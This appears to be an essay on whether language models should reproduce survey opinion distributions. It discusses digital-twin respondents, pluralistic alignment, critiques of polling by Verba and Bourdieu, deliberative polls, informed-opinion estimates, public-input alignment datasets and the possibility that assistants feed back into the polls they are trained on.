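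The combinations of answers that individuals give matter most when simulating people, for instance to find out how many voters oppose both immigration and free trade. Testing whether a model reproduces these combinations requires the files of individual responses, because OpinionQA's percentages don't show which answers came from the same person.

### Pew's test of digital twins

Market researchers and some pollsters now use digital twins, which are language models that answer as a particular person based on that person's profile. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares twins with humans in 19 preregistered studies covering 164 outcomes and describes five systematic distortions.

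In September 2026 Pew published its own test, in which it gave AI models profiles of respondents and compared the synthetic answers with those of real people (Smith et al., 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). The synthetic answers estimated public opinion poorly, and the errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter on the main results, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the synthetic answers tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal.

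A separate chapter covers how synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge. Imitating uncertainty is an odd task for a language model. It has been trained on a great deal of text about most survey topics, and it has to leave that information out to answer like someone who has never thought about them.

In Verasight's experiments, one system was within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in the congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Testing it only on familiar questions would have made it look like a good substitute for a poll.

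Chance error in the human data could explain part of Pew's finding that twins are less accurate for Black adults. Pew's 2026 reference survey has a margin of error of 5.5 points for Black adults and 2.2 points for white adults. Even if the twins matched both groups' true opinions exactly, they would still differ from the survey results by about 2.2 points on average for Black adults and 0.9 for white adults. This could make twins look slightly worse for Black adults, but it doesn't explain the errors for Republicans, who are a large group. It also can't explain why the twins exaggerate differences between groups. Chance error makes the human groups look further apart than they are, and the differences between the twins are even larger.

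Pew has a stake in the question, since its work depends on human respondents. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, promises that "real people, not machines, answer our surveys". More importantly, the test uses Pew's human results as the standard, so it counts every difference between the twins and the people as the twins' error. Dimock, also of Pew, argues that surveys are well suited to measuring attitudes, even if they are bad at predicting who will vote. Mail-recruited panels are off by an average of 2.6 points on questions with known answers, which supports using them as a standard for large differences. A disagreement of 12 points is almost certainly due mostly to the model, while one of 3 points could come from error in either the model or the survey.

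The assumption matters less when testing whether twins can replace a Pew survey, because the survey is then the right standard, as it was for SubPOP. But if the question is whether twins accurately predict what Americans think, the panel's errors count too. Those errors could even raise the scores of twins that have learned the same errors from published polls.

Elections avoid this problem because their results can show errors in both the twins and the polls. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared the two in 14 Senate races. The root-mean-square error in the margin between the parties was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. With only 14 races, a few unusual results could produce a difference of that size. The result also depends partly on guessing who will vote.

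## Whether a model should reproduce what surveys record

Suppose Pew could survey every adult in the country, everyone answered honestly, and neither the wording nor the answer format swayed anyone. The percentages would contain no error, but whether a language model should reproduce them would still depend on what the model is for.

### Three uses for one distribution

Someone who builds a model to predict a poll wants it to reproduce the distribution of answers the poll will find. An assistant that tells people what the public thinks needs the same percentages, but it should report them as survey results, with the date and the population surveyed. A developer may also use the percentages to set how an assistant itself answers contested questions, and this use is the hardest to justify.

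In the 2025 Greek survey, 19% said they would not want homosexual neighbors. A model that simulates Greek respondents should give that answer 19% of the time. An assistant asked about Greek opinion should say that about one in five Greeks gave it in 2025. If a developer trained the assistant's own replies to match the distribution, the assistant would tell about 190 of every 1,000 users who asked that it would not want homosexual neighbors, and those users would not see the other answers.

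Suppose 60% of the public favors a law and 40% opposes it, and 1,000 users ask an assistant whether the law is a good idea. The last column shows the alignment score if we count each reply as a survey answer.

| How the assistant replies | What users hear | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Draws an answer at random from the public's distribution | 600 hear "yes", 400 hear "no" | 1.00 |
| Always gives the majority's answer | 1,000 hear "yes" | 0.60 |
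| Explains both positions and how many people hold each | 1,000 hear both | None, because it doesn't pick an option |

The random draw gets a perfect score, although 48% of users who asked twice would get contradictory answers. Most people would probably find the third kind of reply most useful, but the score can't measure it.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic. A model is distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as the population it is supposed to represent. An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, and a steerable one can answer from whatever perspective the user or developer specifies. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA as widely used tests of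 distributional pluralism.

Sorensen's team recommends distributional pluralism for uses such as simulating a population or piloting surveys, but not for everything. A distributionally pluralistic model repeats a population's prejudices, and its partly random answers are undesirable when a developer needs to control its behavior tightly. The team leaves open which population a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match. They also present evidence that the usual alignment training reduces distributional pluralism, which makes a model a worse simulator but not obviously a worse assistant.

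Surveys can still help build an Overton pluralistic assistant. Sorensen and colleagues suggest asking a population for its answers, grouping them, and keeping those with enough support. The survey then shows which views an assistant should mention, and an error of a few percentage points rarely matters. But an answer's popularity doesn't show whether it is reasonable. A threshold of 10% would admit the Greek objection to gay neighbors and could exclude a minority's well-supported view. The definition therefore also counts answers supported by some evidence and allows developers to add restrictions, for instance for safety. Someone has to make those judgments separately from the survey.

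*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports training a single small model to give several perspectives in one reply. An earlier method did this by combining a general model with others trained on particular communities.

### The case for surveys

The best argument for caring about survey percentages comes from democratic theory. Verba (1996), in *The Citizen as Respondent*, starts from the principle that officials should give equal consideration to everyone's needs and preferences. To do that, they need equal information about everyone. Ordinary political activity doesn't supply it, because people with skills such as planning meetings and giving presentations are better at making themselves heard. About 90% of Americans with advanced education and professional jobs said they did these things, compared with around 5% of workers with a high school education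 and lower-status jobs.

Verba compares two groups that received government benefits. People on welfare were more than twice as likely as Social Security recipients to report serious trouble meeting basic needs such as food and housing. Yet three times as many Social Security recipients had been politically active about their program, and they were eight times as likely to belong to an organization concerned with it. An official who listened only to activists would have heard much less from the people in greater need, whereas a survey also reaches people who are not politically active.

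The argument carries over to language models fairly well. People choose whether to write online, just as they choose whether to write to Congress, so internet text overrepresents people who like writing and have time for it. Surveying a random sample is a way to find out what everyone else thinks, but this advantage has shrunk as response rates have fallen. In 1995 Verba worried about refusal rates of 25% to 30%, and Pew's panel now gets responses from about 3% of the people first selected.

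Verba didn't propose government by survey. Pollsters choose the questions, multiple-choice answers convey little, and people partly repeat what they have heard from officials and the media. People with strong feelings may also deserve extra attention. Among Americans with firmly anti-abortion views, 58% of political activity concerned abortion, compared with 11% among those with firmly pro-choice views, and Verba thought officials could fairly consider that difference in intensity. The strongest examples in the address are about people's own circumstances, such as whether they had trouble paying for food, which respondents know better than anyone. The address gives weaker support for using opinions about trade agreements as a model's target.

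Defenders of reproducing survey results rely on averaging. Page and Shapiro (1988) studied 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once, and found that 58% of the results moved by less than six percentage points. They argue that individual answers may be erratic, but the errors cancel out and leave a stable and sensible collective opinion. An older argument, the Condorcet jury theorem, applies to questions with a right answer. If each of 1,001 people independently has a 52% chance of being right, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but if that chance falls to 48%, the majority is wrong about 90% of the time.

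Both arguments support following the majority, which is different from copying the distribution. As the earlier example of the three publics showed, random guessing can shrink the larger side's share while leaving it in the lead. In the jury example, a model that always gave the majority's answer would usually be right, while one that matched the typical 52–48 split would give the wrong answer 48% of the time.

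Surveys would still have a purpose even if a model could predict every answer. Pew Research Center argues that polls give the public a voice, letting leaders know what hardships people face and what they want done. A perfect prediction would give leaders the same information, but people would not have spoken for themselves or had the chance to give an unexpected answer.

### Isolated answers and public opinion

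Some sociologists deny that adding up separate answers produces public opinion. For Herbert Blumer, an American sociologist who criticized polling in 1948, a public consists of the people discussing an issue at a given time. It forms when the issue arises and disappears when the issue is settled. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Public opinion*, he argued that people take part in a public to different degrees, so a poll that counts everyone equally can't measure public opinion. Arnold, a communication researcher, calls the complaint that polls don't measure public opinion one of the main criticisms of polling.

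The French sociologist Bourdieu made a fuller version of the case in a 1972 lecture, *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973). He argued that pollsters assume that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions are worth the same, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. The first assumption leaves out nonattitudes, but the other two would be a problem even if everyone had a firm view.

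Bourdieu ties the worth of an opinion to the power behind it. A minister of education acts on telephone calls and visits from deans and other influential people, not on polls. Bourdieu calls this mobilized opinion and argues that it is a better guide than a poll to what will happen to the universities. Verba agrees with much of this description but defends polls. He argues that they are artificial because they ignore money, organization and passion, and that this makes them useful to people who lack money or organization.

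Which of them is right depends on what the user asks. If the user asks "What do Americans think about gun control?", equal weights are appropriate. If the user asks "Will Congress pass this bill?", an assistant that relied on the poll would often be wrong, because organized minorities can block what a majority wants.

Bourdieu also objects that people answer polls alone, whereas in real life they form opinions by talking to others and choosing between groups. That difference may explain why polls work well in calm periods and badly in a crisis. The objection is reasonable when a model is used to simulate how a public will react to something new. It applies less to assistants, since a person who asks a chatbot about politics is usually alone too.

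The third assumption, that people agree on which questions are worth asking, is the most problematic for benchmarks. Bourdieu's team searched the files of French polling institutes and found more than 200 questions about education after the protests of May 1968, compared with fewer than 20 from 1960 to 1963. Education had become a problem for the government, and the questions reflected its concerns. Pollsters often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools, but very rarely asked whether the curriculum should change.

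The choice of questions also determined which social class seemed more progressive. The upper classes were more in favor of changes such as a less repressive upbringing for children, while the working class was more in favor of actions such as teachers' strikes. A model that favored both would look closer to the upper classes on a benchmark with more questions about upbringing, and closer to the working class on one with more questions about strikes. Better sampling would not remove this effect. Bourdieu thought researchers could still use polls if they worked out what each group believed it was answering.

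### What people think after a weekend of discussion

James Fishkin's deliberative polls are meant to measure what the public would think if people had the time and information to consider an issue properly. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on the best-known American example, America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from a national random panel spent a long weekend in Dallas. They read briefing materials with arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, discussed them in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. Before and after, they privately rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions without attending.

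The researchers focused on 26 proposals that sharply divided Republicans and Democrats. These are some of the largest changes. The last column gives the minimum distance between the answers before and after, expressed as a loss in alignment score.

| Proposal | Group | In favor before | In favor after | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% | 0.23 |
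| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% | 0.26 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% | 0.19 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | Democrats | 82% | 59% | 0.20 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% | 0.33 |

Averaged over all 26 proposals, the mean rating moved by about 1.1 points among Republicans and 0.7 among Democrats, so the typical loss is at least 0.11 and 0.07. These losses are similar to or larger than the effect of using survey data several years old. The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and the control group changed little, so the weekend probably caused the changes.

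The answers from Sunday afternoon are not necessarily the public's real opinion, because they may have depended on who chose the proposals, wrote the briefings and picked the experts. The process did have safeguards. Participants heard both sides, and the organizers avoided a show of hands so that nobody had to go along with the group. An advisory committee with differing views checked the materials, and over 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence them. But a committee can still agree on a list of arguments that omits one many people would find convincing.

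The direction of the changes is a rough check on whether the organizers were biased. On immigration, Republicans moved towards the Democrats' position on all five of the polarized proposals. If the organizers had favored the left, we would expect the same on the economy, but Democrats became less enthusiastic about several of their own party's economic ideas. This makes a crude political bias unlikely, though it doesn't exclude a bias towards views that policy experts find respectable, such as support for trade and caution about public debt.

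The changes in opinion may also not last. PolicyEd (2022), an educational project of the Hoover Institution, says that participants moderated their views in the short run and asks readers why they later went back to their old ones. But in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found that participants voted differently from the control group about a year later, which they attribute to greater political engagement. If people return to their old opinions once they are back among friends and their usual news, the data fit both the view that everyday life distorted their considered judgment and the view that the weekend briefly distorted their usual one.

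The answers people gave before the weekend of discussion are clearly the better target for predicting a poll, because few people who take a poll have spent three days preparing for it. An assistant describing public opinion could report the figures from both before and after. The arguments that changed people's minds are probably more useful for an assistant's own replies than the final percentages, because users can weigh the arguments themselves but would have to take a figure like "34% after discussion" on trust.

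### Estimating informed opinion without a meeting

Bringing people together is expensive, so the political scientist Scott Althaus estimated informed opinion from ordinary surveys. Some surveys include factual questions about politics, such as which party controls Congress. Althaus, in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, argues that low and uneven knowledge makes polls misrepresent what people want, and that this matters more than the better-known problems with wording and sampling. The method looks at how opinion varies with knowledge within each kind of person, then calculates what the result would be if everyone knew as much as the best-informed people like them. In simplified form, the statistical model is

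$$\log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 K_i + \beta_2 D_i + \beta_3 K_i D_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that person *i* supports a policy, $K_i$ is their score on the factual questions, and $D_i$ stands for characteristics such as education, income or party. The last term allows knowledge to affect different groups differently. After fitting the model, the researcher sets $K_i$ to the top score for everybody, leaves $D_i$ as it is, and averages the new probabilities.

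Here is an invented public of 1,000 people:

| | Well informed | Poorly informed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 graduates | 300 people, 70% in favor | 200 people, 60% in favor |
| 500 others | 100 people, 40% in favor | 400 people, 60% in favor |

An ordinary poll finds 61% in favor. Assigning everyone the opinions of well-informed people in their own group gives 55%, the average of 70% and 40%. Ignoring the poorly informed would instead give 62.5%, because three quarters of the people left would be graduates. The method is therefore meant to avoid giving educated people extra votes, which critics often suspect it of doing.

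Althaus applied this approach to American election surveys from 1988 and 1992 and found significant distortions. The public looked more progressive than the estimate of informed opinion on some issues and more conservative on others. As with "don't know" answers, therefore, no single correction would fix every target.

The estimate is sound only if a poorly informed person who learned more would think like a well-informed person of the same age, education, income and so on. But people who follow politics closely may differ from others in ways the survey didn't record. For example, they may enjoy arguments or have learned their facts from partisan sources. In that case, some of the apparent effect of knowledge is due to those differences. Deliberative polls avoid this problem because the same people are interviewed before and after they deliberate.

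Researchers who use a quiz or a briefing book also have to decide what an informed person needs to know. Someone who can't name the chief justice may know a great deal about living on food stamps, which may be more relevant to a question about food stamps. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes a stricter definition of informed preferences from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, in which people would also know how each choice turned out for them. That definition solves this problem in principle, but nobody can collect the data it requires.

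An assistant trained on such estimates would therefore apply that decision in every conversation about the issue, usually without its users knowing. A survey of uninformed opinion at least records something people said.

### An opinion on the law, or on how to answer

The most serious objection to basing an assistant's own replies on surveys is that surveys record stated preferences rather than the values behind them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers shouldn't make satisfying stated preferences the goal. Preferences depend on context, change over time, and result from deeper values and social norms. They are evidence about those values, but a developer who maximizes them can miss what people care about.

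In one of their examples, researchers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but that wouldn't show whether they think such a model should exist, let alone whether writers should have a say. In another example, most of the people rating a model's output are insensitive to some form of discrimination, so averaging their ratings trains the model to do harm.

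Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, and that the people it affects would have to negotiate those standards. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, admits that some choices are hard, leaves decisions to the user and respects the interests of others. They point out that much existing training already works somewhat like this. Raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, rather than anything about their own lives.

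Benchmarks based on opinion surveys tend to merge the question of what people think about an issue with the question of what they want a model to say about it. A woman who opposes abortion may still want an assistant to explain both sides to her daughter. Someone who favors stricter gun laws may not want a company's product to campaign for them. Survey results on abortion or guns, however accurate, don't measure how many people have such preferences. This distinction also explains why Santurkar and colleagues could build OpinionQA and still warn against optimizing for it.

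The proposal has a weakness too, because people may never agree on how an assistant should treat abortion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on norms is easier than agreeing on a ranking of all outcomes, that people can use different systems when nobody else is harmed, and that developers can use norms people would hypothetically agree to. The first two replies are reasonable, but the third brings back the problem of informed opinion, because someone has to say what people would agree to if they negotiated.

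A defender of surveys can also reply that claims about how an assistant should behave need evidence. If developers want to know what people would accept from an assistant, asking a random sample is still one of the better ways to find out. The objection therefore rules out using most existing questions as a basis for default replies, but not surveys in general. Pollsters could ask whether an assistant that gets a question about abortion should give its own view, list the main positions or decline to answer.

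### Other ways of asking people about models

Several projects already ask people about models' behavior instead of their own politics. For PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, 1,500 people from 75 countries started conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. The participants chose their own topics, which partly addresses Bourdieu's complaint that pollsters impose the questions. But they were recruited through an online platform, so the dataset covers most of the 75 countries thinly.

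Community Alignment (2025) is larger but covers fewer countries. More than 3,000 people in the United States, Brazil, France, India and Italy made almost 200,000 comparisons between model replies. Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues built it after finding that models' replies to the same prompt vary less than people's preferences do. If all the replies on offer express similar values, a rater can't show a preference for other values, just as survey respondents can't choose an option that isn't on the list. The team therefore deliberately generated replies that differed from each other.

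In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans for rules that a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on them. Anthropic turned the popular ones into a list of principles and trained a model on it. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in the company's own list. This model showed less social bias in tests than one trained on the company's list, but the two models had similar political leanings on OpinionQA. So public input on rules can change how a model behaves without much change in its survey answers, as we would expect if behavior tests and opinion surveys measure different things.

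| Source | What people judge | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Pew's surveys | Issues, using fixed options | Random samples of US adults |
| America in One Room | Policy proposals, before and after discussion | 526 registered voters from a random panel |
| PRISM | Replies in conversations they started | 1,500 online recruits in 75 countries |
| Community Alignment | Which of several replies is better | Over 3,000 people in five countries |
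| Public input on rules | Rules that other participants proposed | About 1,000 Americans |

The most relevant question appears only in the sources with the weakest samples. The newer sources also have the problems of surveys. A rater may prefer a reply because it is longer or more polite, regardless of the position it takes. Voters on a rule such as "be impartial" may disagree completely about what it requires in a conversation about abortion, and company staff then have to interpret it. In a country where people hide their views from interviewers, they may also hide them from a company that records their chats.

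A sensible next step would be for a survey organization with a random panel to show its members real replies to contested questions, ask which ones they would accept from an assistant also used by people who disagree with them, and publish the results by group. Developers could then look for replies that few people in any group reject. If the results were only averaged across groups, a reply could please 80% of the public and score well even though nearly everyone in a small religious minority found it insulting.

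### When models influence the polls

Using a survey as a model's target assumes that public opinion is independent of the model. That becomes less true as more people ask assistants about politics. A developer could train an assistant on a poll, the assistant could sway some users, and the next poll would record their new opinions.

Let $x_t$ be the share of the public in favor of something in one wave, and $m_t$ the share of the assistant's replies that are in favor. If a share *a* of the public adopts whatever the assistant told them before the next wave, then

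$$x_{t+1} = (1-a)\,x_t + a\,m_t$$

The table starts with 60% in favor and assumes, purely for illustration, that 5% of the public adopts the assistant's answer between waves.

| How the assistant replies | In favor after ten waves |
|---|---|
| Always in favor, like the majority | 76% |
| Matches the latest poll | 60% |
| Matches a poll that overstates support by 5 points | 62.5% |
| Half in favor, half against | 56% |

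The best argument for distributional matching in an assistant is that it is the only policy in the table that leaves public opinion where it was. This holds only if the survey is accurate. If surveys repeat the same five-point error, matching them gradually shifts real opinion in that direction, and later polls correctly record a change that the earlier error caused. Matching old data also slows real change. If opinion moves from 40% to 60% after an event while the assistant still matches 40%, the next poll finds 59%.

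The last row shows that an even split isn't neutral either, since it pulls lopsided public opinion towards the middle. Sorensen and colleagues warn of a similar false balance in Overton pluralism, and suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. That might help, though publishing the percentages could draw people towards the majority, as critics of polls have long feared.

Experiments support one part of the loop, that language models can shift people's opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that favored one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to an attitude survey afterwards. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues (2023) found that a chatbot's advice swayed people's judgments in a moral dilemma even when they knew it came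 from a chatbot. Both experiments used models that are now obsolete and measured opinions soon after the exposure, so they don't show that the effects last until the next survey wave.

The full loop, from poll to training to users and back to the poll, is still a conjecture. Researchers could look for it in a standing panel by recording how often members ask chatbots about politics and comparing how their survey answers change over several waves. Heavy users already differ from other people, so a correlation would be weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if heavy users' opinions moved towards the chatbots' replies on issues where those replies lean one way, and did not change on issues where the replies set out both sides.
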